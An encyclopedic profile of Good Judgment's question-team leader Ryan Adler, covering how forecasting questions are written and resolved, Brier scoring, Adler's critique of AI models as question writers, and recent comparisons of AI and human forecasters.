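# Ryan Adler, Superforecaster and leader of Good Judgment's question team

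## Ryan Adler's career and role at Good Judgment

Ryan Adler works for Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells forecasts of political, economic and other world events and trains people to make them. Adler leads the question team, which writes the questions that the company's forecasters answer. A note at the end of Adler's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (2025) also lists Adler as a managing director and Superforecaster as of late 2025. Superforecaster is Good Judgment's registered trademark for a forecaster it has certified for a record of accuracy. The article reports a test of AI models as question writers, and in it Adler mentions writing forecasting questions "for a living", among other things.

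Longterm Wiki's *Our Team*, a copy of the company's staff list from March 2026, lists Adler as one of three managing directors, in a group of scientists and directors. The company is run by its chief executive, Warren Hatch, who heads a separate management team of four.

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, worded so that people can later settle the answer from stated evidence. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the question team works with clients to turn their topics into questions. The Superforecasters then discuss the questions on a private platform, answer within days and revise as news comes in. An algorithm combines their probabilities into a forecast that the client can follow daily. Because Adler's team works at the start of this process, a badly worded question undermines every later step. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a passage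 that does not mention Adler, discussed how hard it is to turn a loose expectation into a precise forecast and gave Good Judgment's "Questions team" as its example of people with expertise in the problem.

### The tournament

The company grew out of a contest funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which wanted better forecasts of one-off events such as wars and changes of leader. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA supported five university teams to find the best ways of collecting and combining a crowd's beliefs (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. A typical question, released in September 2011, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.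 Over the four years, people made more than a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023) puts the number of forecasters at over 20,000.

IARPA set accuracy benchmarks for the teams and eliminated those that missed them. By the end of the first year, the Good Judgment Project had already met the benchmark for the final year, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. After two years it was the only team left, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). Mellers and colleagues, who were part of the project, write that it won by a wide margin every year. That is fair for the first two years, but no rival university team remained after that, so the later margins were presumably over benchmarks or comparison groups.

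The measure of success was the Brier score, a measure of forecast error. For each possible answer, take the gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. Mellers and colleagues use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster put 60% on Assad staying and 40% on Assad going. Assad stayed, so the score is

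(0.60 − 1)² + (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

If Assad had fallen, the score would have been 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2, and a 50-50 forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens.

Anyone comparing Brier scores needs to know which formula produced them. The chapter gives the results of its own example as 0.16 and 0.36, which counts only one of the two squares. This is the other common version of the measure, used in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. It runs from 0 to 1, and on a question with two answers its score is exactly half that of the first version.

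IARPA averaged the scores over days as well as over questions and people, which rewarded forecasters for being right early. A forecaster who gives the correct answer 60% for the first half of the time a question is open and 90% for the second half gets daily scores of 0.32 and then 0.02, for an average of 0.17. Someone who was at 90% from the first day gets 0.02. These scores can't be calculated until someone has recorded a 1 or a 0 for each answer, which is impossible if people cannot agree on whether the event happened. That is the practical reason a forecasting company needs somebody in Adler's job.

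### How the project found its Superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues credit the win to finding talented forecasters, training them in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, grouping the best of them together, and combining the forecasts in a better way. The evidence for teams is good because the project randomly assigned people to work alone or together, and the teams did significantly better four years in a row.

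The combining rule can make a crowd's forecast more confident than that of any of its members. In effect, it takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raises it to a power that the researchers estimated from past data. If everyone says 70%, or odds of about 2.33 to 1, an illustrative power of 2 raises the odds to 5.44 to 1, or 84%. The rationale is that each person has only part of the evidence, so their agreement justifies more confidence than any one of them has. The rule also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with a better record. It beat a simple average of forecasts in a control group by as much as 60%.

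The word "superforecaster" comes from the fourth item on the list. At the end of each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters to work together. If accuracy were mostly luck, most of them should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Instead, about 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a post from the research group AI Impacts. By luck alone, about 2% would have. The 70% figure somewhat overstates individual talent, because the superforecasters spent the following year in elite teams and may have benefited from better teammates, but it is still far too high to be chance. In the second year the best of them, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14 on a set of questions where even odds on every answer would have scored 0.53 (lower scores are better).

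The selection was a little mysterious to participants. Hatch, who then worked on Wall Street, told Popular Science that he found an invitation to forecast on Tetlock's website and joined one of the virtual teams. After a while, some of the better team members disappeared because the researchers had moved them to the elite teams. Hatch began to copy what they had done, writing down reasons for each forecast and revising it as new information came in, and he received an invitation to join them in the second year. Among the behaviors the project measured, how often people updated their beliefs was the strongest predictor of accuracy.

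### From research team to company

Tetlock and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc. The company seems to have started before the tournament ended, since The Org's directory entry *Terry M* lists another co-founder, Terry Murray, as starting there in November 2014. Murray had managed the research project. Popular Science lists the company's main sources of revenue as consulting, training workshops and access to the Superforecasters, with customers in finance, energy, logistics, philanthropy, defense and intelligence. The company says there are nearly 200 Superforecasters.

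Newcomers now come in through Good Judgment Open, the company's public website, where anyone can forecast and more than 100,000 people do. A person must forecast on at least 100 questions there before the company will consider certification, Hatch writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, a mid-2026 reply to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). Beyond that minimum, the company looks at "accuracy, quality, and other factors", a looser standard than the old cut at the top 2% that leaves it some discretion over who carries its trademark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leonard Barrett* describes one person who took this route. Barrett, a real estate developer, started forecasting the pandemic in 2020, finished 7th of almost 7,000 in a two-year contest on the site, became a Superforecaster and later left real estate to forecast full-time.

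The economist Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University Business School told Popular Science that there are too few Superforecasters, and that finding them takes too long, for most organizations to benefit. He and his colleagues ran a smaller search, with 314 people over nine months, and found two forecasters they judged to be of that class. They concluded that an organization could hold its own contest and use its own best people. Good Judgment sells a program that helps clients do this.

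### Adler's own route

It is unclear whether Adler became a Superforecaster through the original project or through the public website, since Good Judgment uses the title for both the tournament's veterans and later recruits. No date has been found for Adler's certification or arrival at the company. It is also unclear when Adler took over the question team, so the team's earlier work cannot automatically be credited to Adler.

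Adler's training was in law. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, the holder of an account in Adler's name identifies as a Superforecaster. In a comment there, the account holder recalls starting to read US Supreme Court opinions in middle school, never stopping, and later attending law school. The account holder recommends the habit to anyone considering a legal career, and to citizens generally as a way to tell what a judge actually wrote from what the press made of it, adding that appellate decisions show how far procedure reaches into every kind of legal practice. The comment does not mention a degree, admission to the bar or any years in practice.

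In *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting*, an episode of the podcast 3 Takeaways from the weeks around the end of 2024, Thoman asked Hatch what makes a good forecasting question. Hatch replied that getting the question right is half the work, and credited the head of the question team, "trained as an attorney", who attaches to each question something like a little contract on how it will resolve. Hatch did not name this person, but it is very probably Adler, because Adler had been to law school and held the post a year later. Hatch also said that about 0% of questions failed that year, but this was a chief executive's offhand figure about the company's own product, and Hatch did not explain what counts as a failure.

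### Public appearances

Adler's public work for the company is mostly writing. The earliest dated piece is *Forecast in the 2024 UBS Asset Management Investments Recruitment Challenge*, a post from Adler's Forum account that invited students to a forecasting contest on Good Judgment Open. The contest was the company's second such contest with the bank UBS. The post pitched it to readers interested in "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

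Good Judgment's *Welcome to the 2024 UBS Asset Management Investments Recruitment Challenge* gives the rules for the contest, which began in April 2024 and was to have at least 25 questions. Anyone could join, but only full-time undergraduates and master's students graduating in January 2026 or later could win the prize, an invitation for the top three to a networking and coaching event with senior UBS managers. To win, they had to forecast on at least 20 questions, so two or three lucky forecasts weren't enough. According to Good Judgment's page, UBS posed the questions. It is unclear whether Adler helped draft them.

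Two articles followed in the company's newsletter in 2025. The first, on 7 August, was about the meaning of "a month" and began with a disagreement on the television channel CNBC over Tesla shares. In its summary, Good Judgment credits Adler with turning the exchange into a short guide to clear wording but does not say that Adler was on the program, so Adler appears to have commented on the argument without taking part in it. The second, in the last weeks of the year, was the one on AI models.

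There is no known webinar, podcast or press interview with Adler. Hatch does much of the public speaking for the company, including the podcast and the Popular Science interview. Good Judgment's *The Superforecasters' Guide to the 2024 Elections* (2024) also announced Hatch as the leader of the election webinar on 10 October 2024.

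## Writing questions that can be forecast and settled

Suppose an investor wants to know whether Tesla is heading for trouble. Nobody could score a forecast on that, because two people could read the same year of news and disagree about whether trouble came. The question team has to ask about something narrower that would still help the investor, such as the share price on a certain day, and word the question so that everyone will agree on the answer afterwards.

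Once the Superforecasters start forecasting the question, the client can see their combined forecast and how it has changed on an online dashboard called FutureFirst. Good Judgment can also summarize the forecasters' reasoning in periodic reports. The last step is resolution, in which the company decides which answer was correct by checking the resolution source, a publication or dataset it named in advance. Clients can also put questions to the public on Good Judgment Open, singly or as a set with its own branded page, and the question team helps write those too.

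Clients and subscribers posed 151 questions to the Superforecasters in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Good Judgment’s 2024 in Review*, a copy of the company's annual review. That was about 13% of the 1,132 questions the company had live across all its platforms that year, but the company may not have thought up all the others. In 2023 Good Judgment Open ran a question labelled "The Economist asks", and its 2022 thread *What forecasting questions should we ask?*, the fifth in a series, let users suggest topics and vote for them. It is unclear how many of the 1,132 questions came from each source.

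### "What's a month?"

The CNBC argument that prompted Adler's August 2025 article was apparently about when a month would be up, to judge by the article's title in Good Judgment's newsletter, *What's a month?*

Such an argument could arise if someone bet on 15 January that Tesla shares would reach a certain price "within a month". The deadline would be 12 February if a month means four weeks, 14 February if it means 30 days, and 15 February if it means a calendar month. If the shares first reached the price on 13 February, they would be too late under the first reading but in time under the other two. A forecaster who had given the bet an 80% chance would get a Brier score of 0.08 if the judge said yes and 1.28 if the judge said no (lower is better).

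A fixed deadline would not be enough to settle this bet, because "reach" could mean a closing price or the price of a single trade at 11 in the morning. If the bet were about the price on a particular date, the market might be shut that day, as it was on the weekend of 14 and 15 February 2026. Adler has written that unless every element of a question is as clear as possible, the result may be "a probability that means next to nothing".

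### A Tesla question, part by part

Forecasters answering Good Judgment Open's *What will be the closing value of shares of Tesla Inc (TSLA)* had to predict the price on 10 April 2026. It is unclear who wrote the question, so it is evidence of the company's practice, not of Adler's drafting.

The exact date prevents arguments about months, and "closing value" prevents arguments about prices that the shares reach only briefly. The resolution source was Google Finance, with its chart set to six months. Financial websites can show different figures for the same day, for example because one includes after-hours trading, so without a named source, each side could pick the site that suits it. The chart setting is presumably specified so that everyone who checks looks at the same thing.

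The company said it would suspend the question on 9 April, and the page gave the exact time as 07:01 UTC on 10 April. That is 12:01 a.m. in California and about six and a half hours before the New York market opens. Without a cutoff, someone could wait until the last minutes of trading, check the price and put 99% on the matching answer. That forecast would score very well but wouldn't help the investor, who could see the same price.

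The question also had a rule for stock splits, in which a company divides each share into several cheaper ones. If Tesla split its stock before 10 April, Good Judgment Open would adjust the price to account for it. Good Judgment had learned the need for this rule from an earlier question. *What will be the closing price of Tesla stock on 31 December* (2019) had no such rule, and its answers ranged from "less than $250" to "more than $400". On 11 August 2020, more than eight months after the question opened, Tesla announced a five-for-one split. This would turn a $1,400 share into five shares of $280, moving the answer from the top range to the second lowest. Good Judgment added a note the same day saying that it would not adjust the price, the opposite of its later rule. Either rule works if forecasters know it from the start, but anyone who had assumed in 2020 that the price would be adjusted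 had already been forecasting on the wrong basis.

Even the later rule has a small gap. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the closing value of shares of Tesla Inc (TSLA)* (2024), which was about the price on 15 November, the rule covered any split before 16 November. The 2026 version covered only splits before 10 April, so a split that took effect on the morning of 10 April was not covered. Such a split was very unlikely, but the omission shows how easily a gap gets into a sentence that someone has written several times before.

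Finally, the 13 possible answers covered every possible price, with 11 ranges, each $40 wide, from $240 to $680 and an open-ended range at each end. Each range was worded like "at least $400.00, but less than $440.00", so a price of exactly $400 belonged to only one. The ranges also made the forecast more useful. In January 2026 the crowd's favorite was $360 to $400, at 24.6%, but an investor worried about a fall could add the probabilities of the three lowest ranges and find a 22% chance of a price under $320.

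### Did the missile launch?

Adler has pointed out that share prices are among the simpler subjects because public data largely settle the answer. Events that people have to describe in words are harder. Hatch has given the example of a North Korean missile that exploded on the pad. One person could say it "launched" because North Korea tried to fire it, and another could say it didn't because it never left the pad.

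Good Judgment Open has had a rule for what counts as a launch since at least January 2022. In its question *Before 1 January 2023, will North Korea launch an ICBM* (2022), an intercontinental ballistic missile counted as launched if there was credible reporting that it "left the ground". A missile that exploded a few seconds into its flight could therefore count, but not one that exploded on the pad. The missile also needed an estimated range of at least 10,000 km, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. If CSIS gave a span, such as 9,000 to 11,000 km, the higher figure would be used. A missile that North Korea presented as a satellite launcher would also count.

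Good Judgment Open's *When will North Korea next launch an ICBM with an estimated range* (2023) used the same definition of a launch, but the company still had difficulty settling the question. North Korea launched a solid-fueled missile on 13 April 2023. The missile had clearly left the ground, but the company could find no credible estimate of its range, so it posted a note saying that it would leave the question open and keep watching. It closed the question only after North Korea launched another rocket, Chollima-1, on 30 May. That rocket was a satellite launcher and crashed into the sea, but the launch counted under the question's rules.

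The correct answer was "before 16 June 2023" whichever launch the company chose, so the delay did not change who was right. But for nearly seven weeks forecasters were predicting something that might already have happened, and had to guess what the company would decide about April as well as what North Korea would do next. The crowd put only 33% on the correct answer in its final forecast, which suggests most people did not expect the April launch to count.

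A strict rule about sources can give the wrong answer to what people wanted to know, even when the question is clearly worded. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. Under the rules, only the US Department of Defense could confirm that a test missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched the missile, but the department refused to comment on the airspace for reasons of national security, so the exchange settled the contract as a "no".

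Gil contrasts this with a bet made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would be "regularly" selling a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. It turned out to be unclear what counted as a restaurant, as selling or as regularly. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave the food away. The two sides needed an arbiter, who was still not certain of the decision after making it. An arbiter with some discretion can settle a question like the Tradesports one according to its intent, but forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's decision too. Good Judgment Open seems to have moved a little toward such discretion. In 2022 it relied on CSIS for the range in every case, while in 2023 it deferred to CSIS only if other reporting was ambiguous, so a launch could count even if CSIS had not reported it.

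Forecasters may also answer a different question from the one asked, even when the wording is clear. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find evidence of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?", felt strongly that it had not, and said no. The best forecasters noticed that polonium could have got there in several ways and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

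### Rigor and relevance

Clear questions are often easiest to write about small things, but clients and governments care about large ones. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question passes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. A question about Spanish bond yields passes this test, unlike "Is the eurozone stable?", but Tetlock concedes that the answer would reveal little about whether the eurozone will survive. Critics compare forecasting tournaments to the drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

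The 2019 Tesla question also had this weakness. By the end, the crowd had put a 100% probability on "more than $400". That was correct, but the forecast didn't indicate how far above $400 the price would go.

Kathryn Cochran, who led the company's question development in 2018 and was then its chief scientist, discussed the trade-off in a podcast interview, NonProphets' *Kathryn Cochran on Designing Good Forecasting Questions* (2018). She and the hosts considered how to write clear and meaningful questions about a hypothetical situation involving Venezuela and Brazil. They also discussed the value of question clusters, the usual remedy. A cluster is a set of small questions that each have a clear answer and together bear on a big one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, for example, Tetlock would ask about clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China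 Sea, drone sales and defense spending, among other things.

Tetlock links the small answers to the big question by asking how likely each event would be if each view were right. In an example with invented numbers, someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. A naval clash has a 60% chance of happening if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the clash happens, the odds that China is becoming more aggressive rise from even to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Three such events would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

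That last step works only if the three events are separate pieces of evidence. If a quarrel over one island caused all three, they should count as little more than one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes asking experts for indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other. In 2015 the political scientist Margaret Levi put a more basic objection to Tetlock, that each event might be a reaction to something particular and that together they might not show that a country is aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they might not, and claimed only that the answers should shift the odds in a debate. This seems right, so a client who buys a cluster of good forecasts still has to judge how much each one matters.

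Another option is to give up some rigor and ask forecasters to predict whether a panel of experts will say at the end of next year that Russia has become more aggressive. This question is close to what a policymaker wants to know, and it has a definite answer, although the answer is only the panel's opinion. Karger and colleagues recommend mixing questions that are easy to settle but may not be relevant with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to settle.

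### Could a firm choose easy questions?

Good Judgment uses its record to sell its forecasts, and it also writes many of the questions behind that record. In an online discussion titled *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, a commenter pointed out that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by learning to ask questions that look harder than they are.

A firm could cut its average error by about four-fifths, without getting any better at forecasting, by asking about things that hardly ever happen. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who knows the true chances can expect a Brier score of 0.5 if they are 50-50, but 0.095 if they are 95 to 5. Tetlock said that about 70% of questions in the tournament's last year ended with the status quo intact. Someone who knew only that, and always gave the status quo a 70% chance, could expect a score of 0.42.

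The discussion grew out of *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a post which complained that individual Superforecasters learn to avoid intractable questions. This was its reading of Tetlock's advice that forecasters focus on questions where hard work is likely to pay off. One reply was that people who skipped a question received the Superforecasters' median score on it, so skipping a hard question did not simply remove it from their record.

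Another commenter accepted the criticism of the firm's choice of questions in some cases, but thought the strategy was becoming less viable as clients supplied more of the questions. Client-supplied questions help because clients are unlikely to pay for answers they already know. But the company helps clients with the wording, and a client may not be able to tell that a question is easier than it looks. This kind of cheating is also limited by the difficulty of predicting which questions will be easy. Tetlock said that experts' guesses about how predictable a question will be correlate at most about 0.25 with how predictable it turns out to be.

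A better safeguard is to compare forecasters who answered the same questions, because an easy question is easy for everyone. The tournament's official benchmarks were always margins over the simple average of a crowd, both when the intelligence community wrote the questions and after the Good Judgment Project took over in the third year with a team of political scientists. Good Judgment Open shows forecasters a relative Brier score, which compares them with others on the same question. The company also says that the Superforecasters beat the futures markets by 22% in 2024 in predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions, which are made at meetings whose dates the Fed sets. Such comparisons are much more informative than a low average score, but a firm can still favor subjects on which it expects its own forecasters to have an edge.

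## Adler's test of AI models as question writers

Adler wanted to know how close AI was to taking over the job of writing forecasting questions. His "$1 Trillion" article is undated but is most likely from November 2025. He wrote it with "December still to go" that year, and it is not listed in a copy of Good Judgment's newsletter archive that ends on 29 September.

Adler's colleague Chris Karvetski wrote a detailed prompt, which the two used to ask the large language models ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler wanted a subject that takes some judgment, unlike interest rates or asset prices, where FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's free database of economic statistics, "already does most of the work".

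Wars are harder to write questions about, partly because governments' claims about them may be false. In 2022, for example, Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions that it only partly controlled. Anyone asking whether Russia will "take" one of those regions has to say whether a declaration is enough.

### The faults Adler found

ChatGPT tended to ask about action by the United Nations. Russia can veto any UN Security Council resolution on the war. The client would learn nothing from even a perfectly worded question about whether the Council will order Russia to withdraw by the end of the year, because every competent forecaster would say about 0%. Questions about the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could be less predictable, but its resolutions don't bind Russia.

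Gemini's questions required casualty counts exact to the last soldier and positions exact to the nearest kilometer, but nobody publishes reliable figures that precise. A question about whether Russia will lose more than 30,000 soldiers in a month could therefore end with two governments giving very different totals and no way to choose between them. Gemini also specified, inconsistently, which sources would settle its questions. If one sentence names the Ukrainian army as the deciding source and another names a think tank's map, the same village could count as both captured and not captured.

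Adler's other complaint about Gemini was "surplusage", a lawyer's term for unnecessary words. These do harm because careful readers assume every word is there for a reason. If a question refers to a "full and complete ceasefire", forecasters will wonder what an incomplete one would look like.

Claude wrote a question about US and EU sanctions with a threshold of 50% but gave no way to measure the sanctions, though Adler thought the framing might look good at first. If a government had frozen the assets of 1,000 people and banned imports of Russian oil, then removing 600 names and keeping the oil ban would lift about 60% of its sanctions by number, but perhaps very little by economic effect. It would be better to ask whether the government will lift the oil ban by a certain date.

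Grok had some of Gemini's overconfidence about data, and many of its questions could not be resolved until long after the fighting ended. Adler considered these questions of little use to policymakers. That judgment is slightly hasty, because policymakers use a forecast before anyone knows the answer. The more serious problem is that nobody could check the forecasters' accuracy in time to know whether to rely on them for the next decision.

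Adler concluded that frontier AI systems "have a very long way to go". He said one or more of the models would certainly get better, and a specialized program would probably give human question writers "a run for our money" before Halley's Comet returns in 2061. He compared the models' progress to Lewis and Clark's expedition to the Pacific, and put the models at Kansas City. The explorers reached the site of Kansas City about six weeks into an outbound journey of about 18 months.

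The comet forecast would be right whether a program competed with Adler's team the following month or 35 years later, and Adler did not define what would count as a run for the team's money.

### How much the test shows

Readers can check several of these criticisms themselves. Russia does have a veto, and nobody publishes exact casualty figures. But Adler describes the questions without quoting them, and doesn't say how many the models wrote or how many had faults. The proportion matters because an editor could delete five bad questions out of 20 and use the rest, but a model that wrote 20 bad ones would be useless.

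Adler also doesn't name the versions of the models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of 2025, so Adler may have tested that model or an older one.

Adler apparently did not compare the models' questions with any written by people. A fairer test would have mixed in some from his own team, hidden who wrote which, and asked Superforecasters to grade them all. Adler suspected that Superforecasters would clamor for clarification of the AI questions, but he does not report showing them any. Human writers make some of the same mistakes. Good Judgment Open's 2023 missile question, which relied on a range estimate that the company then couldn't find, had much the same fault as Gemini's.

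Adler acknowledges that he has a personal stake and describes the result as pleasant. The subject also favored the human side, because a war in which both armies hide their losses is among the hardest subjects to write questions about. The models might have done better on elections or company earnings. Adler mentions only one prompt, and no second round in which the models checked their own drafts for faults.

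### A system that checks its own questions

Adler set aside the easy work of writing simple questions, which software can already do by filling in templates. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, gets many of its questions this way from FRED, Yahoo Finance and other databases, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

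Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They work for FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasters, so they also have a stake, opposite to Adler's. Their system wrote its questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025, probably some weeks before Adler's article appeared.

They started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, to tie the questions to real events. For each text, an AI agent (a model that can search the web and work through several steps on its own) proposed up to seven rough questions. Another agent added exact rules for settling each one. In earlier experiments without web searches, the models made up sources for settling questions and asked whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026.

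Other agents then rated each question for quality, ambiguity, and whether an AI agent could later find the answer. A question needed the top rating on all three to pass. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, about one in nine, after these checks and removing duplicates.

These steps guard against most of the faults Adler found. A check on whether the answer can be found should catch a question that needs exact casualty figures, and a check for ambiguity should catch a 50% threshold with no defined measure. The researchers also required every question to resolve by 31 December 2025, which rules out questions that stay open until a war ends. Another agent made a trial forecast of each question to detect trivial ones, such as those about resolutions that Russia would veto. The researchers had planned to drop any question with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept these questions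 because there were so few.

To see how well this worked, they had an expert forecaster carefully settle 100 randomly chosen questions. The forecaster decided that three should be annulled (cancelled without an answer). For one, a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected. For the other two, the sources named in the question did not publish the data it needed, the same fault seen with Gemini, and all the checks had missed it.

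From these three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the system's questions need annulling, using a standard correction for small samples, (3 + 1) / (100 + 2). They describe the other 96% as verifiable and unambiguous. Metaculus, a forecasting website with human-curated questions, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The researchers say their system matches or exceeds human quality, but the plausible range for its annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, so 100 questions are too few to show that it is better. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for years, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

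The researchers had outside forecasters rate 149 of the questions, and the forecasters accepted only 75%. They rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting, which even a clear question can be, and 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 75% is probably a better guide than the 96% to how many of the questions a client would want, although neither figure comes from a client.

Some evidence suggests that the questions were hard enough for skill to affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, apparently on the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score (lower is better). About 29% of the questions resolved as "yes", so a forecaster who gave every question a 29% chance would have scored about 0.21.

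The system also wrote questions on topics other than prices and statistics, including 121 on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 on oversight of Iran's nuclear program. But a random sample of 100 would include only about eight of the Gaza questions, so the annulment rate is weak evidence of how the system handles wars.

The researchers also automated resolution. They used three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, and a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, decided when the three disagreed. On the 100 questions that the expert resolved by hand, the agents gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions. They annulled only five of all 1,499 questions, while the expert's rate of 3% would imply about 45. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. They tended to accept a snippet from a search page without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. This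 legalistic checking took the human expert an average of 13 minutes a question.

Adler's results and FutureSearch's can both be right. Adler seems to have judged what the models wrote in response to one prompt, while FutureSearch discarded almost nine out of ten drafts and counted only the rest. If bad drafts are easy to discard, the quality of the average draft doesn't matter much. So the specialized program that Adler expected before 2061 may have existed before Adler's article came out. Nobody has published a comparison of its questions with Good Judgment's, so it is unknown whether it could compete with Adler's team.

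### Good Judgment's own tools

Within a year of Adler's article, Good Judgment was using AI to help write questions. In mid-2026 Hatch wrote that the company was building its own "question-generation tools" and promised more details soon. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to a claim that AI had caught up with Superforecasters, says that the company has been using AI across its work, including to generate questions and write reports, but that people are always involved in client work. There is no known public description of the tools, and it is unclear whether Adler helps to build them or how many of the team's questions start as AI drafts.

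Hatch still regards writing questions as a human strength, and objects that no leaderboard measures it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made a similar complaint earlier in the year. The objection is fair, since forecasters on leaderboards all receive finished questions. But FutureSearch's annulment rates and expert ratings do measure part of question writing, and Good Judgment could publish the same figures for its own questions.

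AI forecasters can sometimes find faults in a person's question too. In mid-2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch's forecaster how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It answered 7% and warned that a halving might be hard to demonstrate because the US does not routinely count colds across the population. This is only one example, but Gemini had missed this kind of problem in the questions it wrote for Adler.

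### AI as a forecaster

AI has made faster measurable progress at answering forecasting questions than at writing them. In a survey published in February 2026, the median Superforecaster expected AI to beat the Superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that the scores of several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the Superforecasters' score. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the Superforecasters on questions taken from prediction websites, which depend more on judgment than the questions built from databases.

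AI also overtook humans in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and in July Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. AI systems finished first and second in that contest. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Alexander was more cautious about conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI had done significantly worse on those in a test about a year earlier.

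In the latest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, when, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

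Hatch objects that none of this shows AI has caught up with Superforecasters. ForecastBench last collected their forecasts in 2024, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically for question difficulty. It concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the Superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update more often. Hatch also notes that Metaculus's professionals are not Superforecasters. He wants a contest with the same questions, starting time, access to information and scoring rules for both sides, and enough questions for a meaningful result. He has invited the leading AI companies to take part and says none has responded.

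Hatch is right that the ForecastBench result is indirect. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also describes the recent results as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests, even though he works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. But the Metaculus comparison doesn't rely on old forecasts, and it shows a large human lead shrinking to almost nothing in about a year. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's professionals as winning every quarterly competition "by a large margin", which was not true of spring 2026. Superforecasters may be better than these professionals, but unless they are much better, AI is close to them too.

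The Financial Times ran the test closest to the contest Hatch wants, using the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's account, an AI system did about as well as the financial markets, and the Superforecasters did better than both. The newspaper ran the AI on past decisions, with controls to keep it from knowing the results, so this was not a live contest. The Fed normally makes only eight of these decisions a year, and the differences between forecasts could be tiny. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the Superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the markets put it in the low 90s. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of about 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

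As of early December 2026, no one appears to have held the full contest. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results are known. Good Judgment said in advance that repeating the old format would not answer its objections. Good Judgment's latest comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), was with a betting market. The Superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races and Polymarket scored 0.101, with one race still undecided.

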